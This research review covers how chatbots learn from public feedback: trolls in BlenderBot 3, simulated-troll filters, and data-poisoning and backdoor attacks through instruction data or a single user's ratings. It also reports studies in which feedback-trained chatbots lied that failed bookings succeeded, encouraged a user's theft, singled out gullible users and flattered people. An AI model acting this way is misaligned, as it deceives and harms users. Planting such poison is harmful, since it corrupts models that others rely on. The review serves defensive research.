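Most of the human messages that crowdworkers called bad were not hostile. The workers marked 10.3% of all human messages as inappropriate, less than a third of those they called bad, and 10.7% as ignoring what the bot had just said. People talking to a machine change the subject, repeat themselves and type nonsense to see what happens. A bot that imitated them would learn these habits as well as the insults.

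Users could also press thumbs up or thumbs down on the bot's messages and give a reason for a thumbs-down. They flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, but crowdworkers judged 46% of those to be good. Crowdworkers approved of 82.5% of the messages that had received no feedback, so the flags were still informative. But treating every flag as correct would have trained the bot to avoid about a thousand replies that crowdworkers found acceptable.

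Trolls can explain only a little of this disagreement. Crowdworkers approved of 50% of the messages flagged in adversarial conversations and 44% of those flagged in standard ones, so the flags were nearly as unreliable when users were behaving well. Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. A user who insults a chatbot can still give an honest thumbs-down to an answer that makes no sense. Some users may also have been right and the crowdworkers wrong. For example, a cheerful reply to a remark about a funeral might offend the person who made the remark but not the three crowdworkers who review it.

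The share of hostile users also depends on the setting. Before the launch, Meta tested the bot on people recruited through a small advertising campaign, and they were much less adversarial. After the launch brought press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues contrast this with Shuster and colleagues' fantasy role-playing game, where players earned points for staying in character and mostly behaved well. The 30% figure comes from one heavily publicised chatbot made by a controversial company, so other developers could see a quite different share.

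### Training BlenderBot 3x

The successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from this record through a reward model, a classifier that labelled messages good or bad. Xu and colleagues compared several sources of training data for it. The reward model labelled 80.7% of test messages correctly when trained on 94,428 ratings from users, and 88.8% when trained on 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers. Adding a filtered version of the users' ratings to the crowdworkers' raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison may overstate how much more valuable a crowdworker's rating is than a user's, because the correct answers in the test also came from annotators, which favoured models trained on crowdworkers' judgements. The experiment shows that users' ratings are a poor guide to what crowdworkers think, but not necessarily to quality.

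The reward model then labelled the bot's past messages as good or bad, including the great majority that no user had rated. Training made the good messages more probable and applied Cringe loss to the bad ones, which lowers the probability of each token in a bad message relative to an alternative to which the model already gave a high probability. The researchers ran three rounds of this process. They also discarded positive examples from any user who had written unsafe messages in the same conversations.

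Trials on a smaller version of the bot, with 3 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, show how much the labelling contributed. Before the training, the reward model rated 83.3% of the bot's replies as acceptable. Training it to imitate everything that users had written lowered this to 79.0%. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised it to 85.1%, but made the replies less similar to a set of reference replies from the research lab. Labelling the messages with the full reward model before training raised it to 90.4%. This last figure overstates the improvement, because the same reward model chose the training examples and scored the results.

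Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the full-sized BlenderBot 3x's responses good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Feedback from members of the public who talked with the bots also favoured the new one, which received a thumbs-up on 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for the old one.

The improvement from 85.3% to 94.4% is weak evidence of how the bot handles hostile users, because Xu and colleagues measured it on 213 conversations they had selected as safe. Their separate safety tests, on the small version, are more informative. In the most adversarial conversations, 64.2% of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 59.8% after training with the reward model, so the training that improved the bot's conversation did not make it safer. The researchers suspect that safety was only one of many things the reward model encoded, and that some of the messages it approved were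 themselves unsafe.

Showing the model explicitly what to do did work. The researchers took conversations in which users had exposed unsafe behaviour and replaced each unsafe reply with one they had written, which politely declined to discuss the subject. This made 99.4% of the bot's replies safe in the most adversarial conversations. However, the first version also began refusing to discuss harmless subjects, and the reward model's approval of its replies fell to 39.7%. Varying the refusals and training the bot not to use them in safe conversations brought approval back up to 90.4% and kept safety at 99.6%.

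Hostility is only part of the problem with public input, since later attempts to learn from ordinary conversations have also had mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) collected the complaints, corrections and requests for clarification that people made in passing in two large sets of chat logs. Training on the content of this feedback helped models answer short questions, but not longer and more complex ones.

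### Simulated trolls

No one can be sure which users in the BlenderBot 3 data were trolls, so several of the same Meta researchers built SafetyMix, a test in which they knew who the trolls were. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, which simulates users who supply short texts and label each one safe or unsafe. The researchers train a classifier on these labels, then test it on 1,000 texts with reliable labels.

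Half the simulated users are helpers, who label everything correctly. The other half are trolls, all of the same kind within each experiment. The standard troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time. The master troll does the same, but with texts that are harder to judge, such as insults containing no rude words. The lazy troll often labels at random. The safe troll marks everything safe, and the unsafe troll marks everything unsafe. The gaslight troll sends only hard-to-judge unsafe texts and marks them all safe.

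The classifier got 4% of the test examples wrong when all the users were helpers. When half were standard trolls, about 40% of the labels were false and the error rate rose to 31%.

All the filters use the same procedure to find suspicious labels. The researchers split the data into several parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. A label that differs from the prediction counts as suspicious. A per-example filter removes every suspicious label, while a per-user filter removes everything from users with too many of them. The combined filter first removes everything from the worst users, then removes any suspicious labels that remain.

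A further method gives each label a trust score, which mixes evidence about the label with evidence about the person:

trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the model assigned to the label the user gave, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α is the weight given to f. Suppose Ben and Mia each mark the sentence "You people always do this" as safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. For Ben, g is 0.9, and for Mia it is 0.2. If α is 0.5, Ben's label scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, and Mia's scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps Ben's label and discards Mia's, although the two labels are identical.

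The table shows the classifier's error under each filter. The last column shows the error after the researchers used their own knowledge to remove the trolls' false labels.

| Other half of the users | No filter | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Trust score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
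| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Information about users helps filter out bad labels. Against standard trolls, the combined filter reduced the error to 12%, compared with 19% for the per-example filter. Removing whole users was too crude on its own, because even these trolls labelled a fifth of their examples correctly and the classifier had little training data to lose. The combined filter caught 83% of the trolls' bad labels, but 46% of the examples it removed were labelled correctly.

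None of the six filters that Ju and colleagues tried helped against gaslight trolls. Five left the classifier worse than no filter, and the sixth made no difference. The likely reason is that the filters score each label with a model trained on the same contaminated data. When half the users label insults as safe, the model may learn to predict "safe". Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 that a certain veiled insult is safe. A troll's "safe" label then gets f = 0.8 and a helper's "unsafe" label would get 0.2, so a filter keeps the wrong label and removes the correct one. The per-example filter's results fit this explanation, since it caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages and 71% of what it removed came from helpers. But the explanation can't be complete, because the per-user filter removed only trolls' messages in this experiment, caught 63% of them, and still produced the highest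 error in the table.

SafetyMix is a small experiment. Its classifier had 128 million parameters, very small even for 2022, and learned from 200 texts by about 20 simulated users. A larger model with more prior knowledge of insults might detect the gaslight trolls. The trolls are also oversimplified, since each follows only one rule, and half is a very high proportion of trolls.

A second test, on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users, supports the main finding. Information about a person's other messages again made it easier to identify the ones that crowdworkers considered bad. But users had not labelled these messages, so the test did not involve false feedback. The BlenderBot 3x work provides better evidence on that problem. Xu and colleagues applied one of the per-user filters to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%, a much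 smaller gain than the filters achieved against most simulated trolls. The filter may have missed the trolls, but it seems more likely that few people were rating in bad faith and that most of the noise came from sincere users with different opinions.

### Attacks that need few examples

The trolls in SafetyMix do general damage, and it takes many of them to do it. Data poisoning, which means placing misleading examples or ratings in training data to make the trained model misbehave, can have a narrower aim. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain word or phrase, known as the trigger. Ordinary tests usually miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

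*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of poisoning with instruction data. Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks written as instructions, and developers had begun to take examples from outside users. Wan and colleagues added 100 poisoned examples to about 5,000 ordinary ones to make models treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. On tasks it had not trained on, a poisoned model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him, but its accuracy on other texts did not suffer. When every poisoned example had a correct label, so that a person checking the data would have found no error, the model still misjudged 55.6% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond.

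Wan and colleagues also tried filtering. A model tends to predict poisoned examples badly at first, so they removed the 6.3% of the training data that it predicted worst. This removed half the poisoned examples and cut the misjudgements to 35.2%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by three percentage points. A model that had trained for longer had already learned the poisoned examples, so the researchers would have had to discard 53% of the data to remove half of them.

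Researchers had generally described attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, bigger datasets offer protection, because no one could plausibly supply that share of a huge dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that this assumption fails for simple backdoors. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

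The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training where a developer would normally use conversations and ratings. Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean ones or 100,000.

Although one message among trillions of tokens has almost no influence, a determined person could write a few hundred messages with a common purpose, and that many can strongly influence a narrow behaviour. However, Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes it as covering simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors somewhat, and the researchers did not test whether one planted at the start would survive the full process that turns a raw model into a commercial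 assistant. It is also an extrapolation to say that the number of messages needed stays constant in models with far more than 13 billion parameters.

General damage, unlike a targeted attack, depends on the share of the training data that is corrupt. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupt, and measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. The gap grew roughly in proportion to a power of the corrupt share. Two hundred and fifty documents in a very large dataset would therefore barely affect a model's overall quality. Trolls who want to repeat the popular story about Tay by spoiling the whole character of a model trained in batches need to supply a substantial part of the data, whereas somebody who wants one specific behaviour may not.

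### Ratings from a single user

Most chatbot users have less power than an attacker who can write training examples. Many can only type prompts and rate the answers the model writes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one such user could still change a model for everybody. Their simulated attacker used prompts that sometimes led the model to state a falsehood, then upvoted the falsehood and downvoted the truth. They mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the result.

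In one experiment, 200 of the 2,000 ratings came from an attacker trying to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false description in a multiple-choice question 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. The rate for false financial news rose from 34% to 81%. As with backdoors, the number of bad ratings mattered more than their share, and a hundred still had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

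The attack was much less effective when the model had to write its own answer. When asked an open-ended question about the invented animal, the model mostly reverted to what it knew before. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after an attack with 200 ratings. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it assert something that contradicts its knowledge. If so, programmers who rely on AI assistants are most at risk from this attack.

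One user submitting 200 ratings on the same odd subject should also be fairly easy to spot. A developer could limit how many ratings from each account enter the training data, though an attacker could respond by opening more accounts. The experiment shows what unfiltered ratings can do to a small open model, but not how vulnerable ChatGPT or any other commercial service is, because Hillel and colleagues could not examine the safeguards that commercial developers use.

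### Defences in 2026

Filters have not solved the problem of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, and they recommend that developers also audit the model after training. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) presents a method for repairing poisoned instruction-tuned models. The method worked even when the trigger was an ordinary phrase somebody might use in a request, and it left performance on clean tasks within 1.4 percentage points of a never-poisoned model's.

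For ratings, one proposal makes no attempt to find the attackers. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses some of the comparisons in a dataset, so that the worse answer appears as the better one. They show that for a simplified class of models, reversing a comparison always shifts the training step by the same amount,

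s = β × ‖v‖

where v is the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two answers, ‖v‖ is its length, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The developer can calculate s for every comparison in advance, without knowing which ones are false. If at most K comparisons are false, the developer can discard the K with the largest s, or give them less weight, so that whatever the attacker reversed among the rest can do only limited harm.

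Discarding the comparisons with the largest s can lose useful data even when nobody is attacking. These comparisons are between very different answers, such as a flattering and a candid reply to the same question, and an honest verdict on them may be the most instructive in the dataset. The developer also has to guess K. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the attack and the defence together can move the training step from where complete and honest data would have put it. In its simplest form, that limit is looser than the one for ordinary training. Without any defence, K reversals among N comparisons can shift the step by at most the sum of the K largest values of s, divided by N, and the formula for the defended version contains this same term plus others. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that discarding data is better than doing nothing in the worst case, and the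 researchers note that it doesn't rank methods. In their experiments, discarding helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the comparisons with the largest effect.

### Whose judgement a filter relies on

A different defence keeps track of who gave each rating. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give every rater a trust value α, a separate quantity from the α in SafetyMix, and multiply the difference between two answers' rewards by it:

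P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α × (r(A) − r(B)))]

If answer A's reward is 1.39 higher than the other answer's, a rater with a trust value of α = 1 chooses A 80% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 chooses A 20% of the time. Training estimates the rewards and the trust values together. A consistent troll gets a negative α, so the system learns from the troll by reversing each rating.

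If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the gap becomes −1.39 and the reliable rater's α becomes −1. Their product is still 1.39, so the rater still chooses A 80% of the time. Every other rater's choice probabilities also stay the same. The ratings therefore fit equally well whether answer A is better and most of the raters are honest, or A is worse and most of them are trolls. Collecting more ratings from the same people cannot show which is true, however many they give.

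Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by starting training with every reward at zero and equal trust in everyone, so that the larger group determines the direction. They call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". In simulations, the method found the correct rewards in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and the reversed rewards in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three adversaries. When trust started equal but the rewards started at large random values, the method found the correct rewards in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, because it assigned trust to whichever raters happened to agree with the random start. The simulated raters judged abstract sequences of behaviour, and further tests used simulated robots, but the ambiguity comes from the formula and would be the same for chatbots.

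Every filter in these experiments needs a prior judgement about what is good or whom to believe. Xu and colleagues relied on crowdworkers and on a safety classifier trained largely on crowdworkers' labels. The SafetyMix filters relied on agreement with the rest of the data, which is why the gaslight trolls could turn them against the helpers. Even Yang and colleagues' method, which does not classify individual ratings as true or false, assumes that no more than K are false.

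In practice, an honest minority can look like a group of trolls. Suppose ten people rate jokes about disability, and the three who are disabled consistently object to jokes the other seven enjoy. If such jokes make up most of what they rate, a method like Hosseini and colleagues' could give the three a negative trust value and treat each objection as a recommendation, which would be worse than ignoring them. A developer can reduce the risk by having people rate a wide range of material, since the three presumably agree with the others about spelling mistakes and wrong directions to the station. But someone still has to judge, on grounds other than the ratings, that these three are dissenters whose opinion ought to count and that the gaslight trolls are not.

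The outside judgement is sometimes easy to obtain. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, or look up whether the stock market fell, and a rating that contradicts the result is wrong however many people gave it. Hardly anyone would object to a filter that removed certain slurs, either. But neither checking facts nor filtering slurs helps much with the BlenderBot 3 replies that users called inappropriate and crowdworkers called good. Somebody has to decide whose verdict to use for those replies, and Meta chose the crowdworkers'.

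*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training a model on the messages people send after reading its answers, and acknowledges that the method alone cannot distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. The paper suggests giving the model principles for interpreting what users say. The developer, or whomever the developer asked, would have to supply those principles. They would need to address sycophancy as well as trolling, because people who reward sycophancy are usually sincere, and a filter that looks for agreement among users will keep their ratings if enough of them like being flattered.

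## Sincere users: experiments on training for approval

Honest people can teach a chatbot bad habits because they usually rate an answer before they know how good it was. Suppose Ana gives a heart to an answer that told her she was kind to praise her brother's novel. The heart still counts in full if her brother then sends the manuscript to forty publishers and hears nothing, because she learns this months later, when nobody is asking her to rate anything. It also counts in full if the chatbot told her something false about publishing, which she may never discover.

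*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives two further reasons why sincere ratings mislead. People like answers that support what they already think, and they can't see everything a system does. When a chatbot books a flight, for example, the user rates the chatbot's report of the booking, and that report may be false.

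### How flattery affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides evidence that people prefer flattering answers and that these answers do them some harm. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers to judge them. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

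The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This matches the average of the results for three datasets (48%, 51% and 47%). The 51% is a difference from a human rate of zero, which was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. The 49% is therefore probably best read as a rough percentage-point gap, not a ratio.

In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, the researchers then compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of what the user had done. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the Reddit crowd had judged them wrong, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who received sycophantic replies felt more "in the right", by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined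 disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Training a model on those quality ratings would train it to make people less willing to apologise. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of the reply but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

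The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot separate how much the flattery raised people's confidence from how much the criticism lowered it. The experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether anyone later apologised. The effects were smallest in the real conflicts. No one had established who was at fault in those, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

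### Training on simulated users

Cheng and colleagues collected ratings from participants but did not train a model on them. Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the tests. A second copy played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, except in one task, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because Llama was not realistic enough. A third model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of task.

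| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about drinking, gambling, theft and similar problems | Support for what they wanted to do | To encourage them, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event with a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
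| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Going ahead, which led to a pleasant experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had clicked thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had clicked thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only individual answers marked good or bad, then made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the approved ones and less likely to write answers like the disapproved ones. The updated chatbot held the next batch, and the process continued until the ratings stopped rising.

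Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so no one would notice. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

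All the users in these runs rewarded the bad behaviour, which is implausible for people who want help with an addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users. Most gave high ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful plans. The chatbot could read background notes that described these users as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while it continued to advise the other 98% properly.

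Some invented ratings show why such a small group matters. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 8 out of 10 and encouragement 3, while the 2% of users who are gameable do the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.9. If it encourages everyone, the average falls to 3.1. If it encourages only the gameable users, it averages 8.0, the highest possible. Training for the highest rating therefore favours telling the two groups apart. The gain over giving everyone sound advice is only a tenth of a point, so a developer who watched only average satisfaction would have little reason to suspect that the chatbot was treating some users differently.

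In another version, half the users were gameable and differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue, with no note that they were gullible. The chatbot learned to treat them differently even faster. When the two groups opened with identical messages and the chatbot had to infer the difference during the conversation, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. Williams and colleagues point out that crowdworkers are less exposed to this problem, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it and so can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

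### Safeguards that failed

The researchers added standard safety data to the training, up to three-quarters of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations. They also had GPT-4o-mini inspect the conversations and veto harmful ones before the chatbot learned from them. They tested several versions of this filter, including one that judged answers against written principles and one that used vetoed answers as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political tasks, the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

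In the booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about its success. Instead, the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Travellers discover a false confirmation when they reach the airport, but users who have decided to stay at home may never suspect anything.

Standard tests largely missed the damage, which was in effect a backdoor created by the training rather than by an attacker. The researchers ran two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on the trained models, and the scores often did not change even when every user had been gameable. With 2% gameable users, the differences from the original model disappeared. The extra safety data improved the scores on these tests but not the models' behaviour in the conversations they had trained on.

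A simulation cannot show how often this happens with real people. A language model told to reward encouragement will do so, but it is unknown how many people would give a thumbs up to a chatbot that told them to start smoking again. Real users also rate very few messages, and Williams and colleagues assumed that they would rate the very best and worst conversations. Their booking tool failed every time, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead reliably to good experiences. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions. For support from real people, they cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF made models better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right. That study used factual and programming questions, where much less is at stake.

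### How a small preference grows

The simulated users' preferences were strong and, in most tasks, universal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that a much weaker preference can be enough. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A equal 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. The sycophancy of a model is then

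S = the average of A over the model's answers to such prompts

This definition covers only false beliefs. Telling Ana that she was kind would not count.

Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/τ, the inverse of the RLHF penalty. Training reweights each answer's original probability by exp(βr), so a larger β means stronger optimisation.

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that new novelists always have to pay their publisher. Before RLHF, the chatbot agrees with her in 30% of its answers and corrects her in the rest. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correction, 60% prefer the agreeing one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that preference into a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.405. If all agreeing answers have the same reward, and all corrections do too, the trained chatbot agrees with Ana this often:

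0.3 × exp(0.405β) / [0.3 × exp(0.405β) + 0.7]

With β at 1, the result is 39%. It rises to 59% with β at 3 and to 96% with β at 10.

Real answers vary in quality. In general, training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. When β is small, this amounts to comparing their average rewards. When β is large, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and one in ten, unusually charming, earns 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and with β at 0.5 the chatbot's rate of agreement falls from 30% to 26%. With β at 2 it rises to 71%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are the charming kind. A developer who tested the model after light training could therefore conclude that RLHF was making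 it more honest, and then undo the improvement by training harder.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers / average of exp(βr) among corrections)

or zero if this is negative. In the simple example λ is 0.405, which cancels the raters' preference and returns the chatbot to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the original, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what else the ratings taught.

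The penalty only prevents an increase in agreement, so the chatbot still agrees with Ana 30% of the time. The penalty also requires a program that detects whether an answer endorses the user's belief, and training may produce answers that the program misclassifies. Most importantly, somebody has to know from a source other than the ratings that the belief is false.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they tested the theory behind it. They used factual questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Answers that endorsed the mistake earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept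 the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, but more truthful on the rest, which were the majority.

They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the misconception. They have not tested this. If they are right, organic users are especially prone to the problem, since they nearly always rate answers to their own messages.

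### Ratings, pretraining and personal profiles

The amount of harm depends on how biased real raters are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user, and to judge whether the user's claim deserved validation. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' judgements, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered choices from people in five countries.

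The researchers call this preference weak and note that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user had stated a fact correctly. They conclude that the evidence weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. Their reading of the data seems right, but a weak preference could still have a strong effect on a model trained on it. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's raters chose the more validating answer 59% of the time, almost the same as the 60% in the example about Ana. The study did not train any models on the three collections, so it cannot show how much training would have amplified the preference.

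The three collections also differ on the cases that matter most. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly against it. Voters in Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, so its larger gap fits the conjecture about people rating their own conversations. But the collections also have different participants, topics and instructions, any of which could explain the difference.

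Ratings cannot be the whole cause, because many models yield to users before any training on preferences. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of 30 openly available models, from early pretraining (when a model learns to predict large amounts of text) to public release. One test item describes someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, for example that the act was wrong. The user then either said it was acceptable, without giving a reason, or made a neutral remark. The researchers measured yielding by how much more often the model abandoned its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

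In the model OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps when the developers began adding examples of instructions and responses to the pretraining text. K2-Horizon already yielded in its earliest available version. In Apertus, most of the increase came later, when the developers trained it to imitate good answers. The final stages of training then increased yielding in some models and reduced it in others, and the typical change between the end of pretraining and release was 11 points.

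The later training stages had more effect on which questions a model gave way on. For Tülu-3 8B, the version saved after preference training predicted most of the released model's pattern, while another model built from the same pretrained base predicted little of it. Two models can therefore have similar average scores but give way on different questions.

Huang and Cai's measure counts every verdict the model abandons, including mistaken ones it was right to give up. Their main test allows only two verdicts. They also can't isolate the effect of human ratings, because developers change the data, the training method and the length of training together. Their results do show that ratings alone don't explain sycophancy in most of these models.

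There may be no good answer to what share of sycophancy comes from ratings, because the effect of biased ratings multiplies with the pretrained model's own tendency to agree. With the same 60–40 raters and a β of 3, training raises the chatbot's rate of agreeing with Ana's mistake to 59% if it started at 30%, but only to about 3% if it started at 1%. Biased ratings therefore add little sycophancy when the pretrained model is already confident of the facts.

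Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 released models a series of messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science reduced the rate slightly. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to user profiles, not how often real memory features cause inappropriate agreement.

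Replacing human raters with a model does not remove the pressure towards sycophancy. In another experiment, the Meta researchers asked a language model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the scheme for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 such schemes agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers, compared with 36.9% for schemes based on the opposite values. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they expected them to increase inappropriate agreement. Values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

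### Whether the tests measure flattery

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) review how researchers measure sycophancy. They argue that flattery is something one person does to win another's favour, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the models' answers. In a common test, researchers ask a model "Are you sure?" and count how often it abandons a correct answer. A model could fail because it defers to users, or because it would change its answer after any interruption. Batzner and colleagues would prefer a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", unless researchers ask people how they perceive the answers.

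Their complaint about the tests is reasonable, and later work has partly addressed it. For example, Huang and Cai's neutral remark helps to distinguish deference from general instability. But an answer can be sycophantic even if people don't perceive it as flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and the effect on their judgement was stronger when they thought the adviser was objective. This suggests that flattery does the most harm to people who don't notice it, and a survey of perceptions would miss them.

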